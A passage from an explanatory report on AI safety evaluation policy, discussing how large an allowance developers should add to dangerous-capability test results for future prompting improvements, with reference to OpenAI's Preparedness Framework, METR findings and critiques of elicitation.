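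According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, OpenAI's April 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do but does not discuss the details of the tests. In practice, OpenAI has acted cautiously without stating a margin. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Because this standard does not require proof of the capability, it leaves some room for better prompts, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

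### Whether the allowance is too small or too large

Critics have mostly questioned whether developers can justify any margin. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind safety tests that evaluators often cannot support. It proposes that regulators require a halt to development if a developer cannot justify these assumptions. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* calls Meta's elicitation very poor, which would make its measured scores too low even before allowing for future prompts. Attempts to forecast how large the margin should be are at an early stage. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, build on the compute-equivalent gain but warn that their work contains a lot of guesswork.

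A fixed allowance could also be too large, which would lead developers to restrict models that pose little danger. METR's own improvements added little to a well-trained model, and several newer models gain less from prompts than their predecessors did. But both findings concern known techniques, and METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could keep a smaller buffer if they monitored how people use a model and blocked dangerous improvements as they appeared. This works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, nobody can stop users from applying a better prompt, so the buffer has to cover any improvements they may find.
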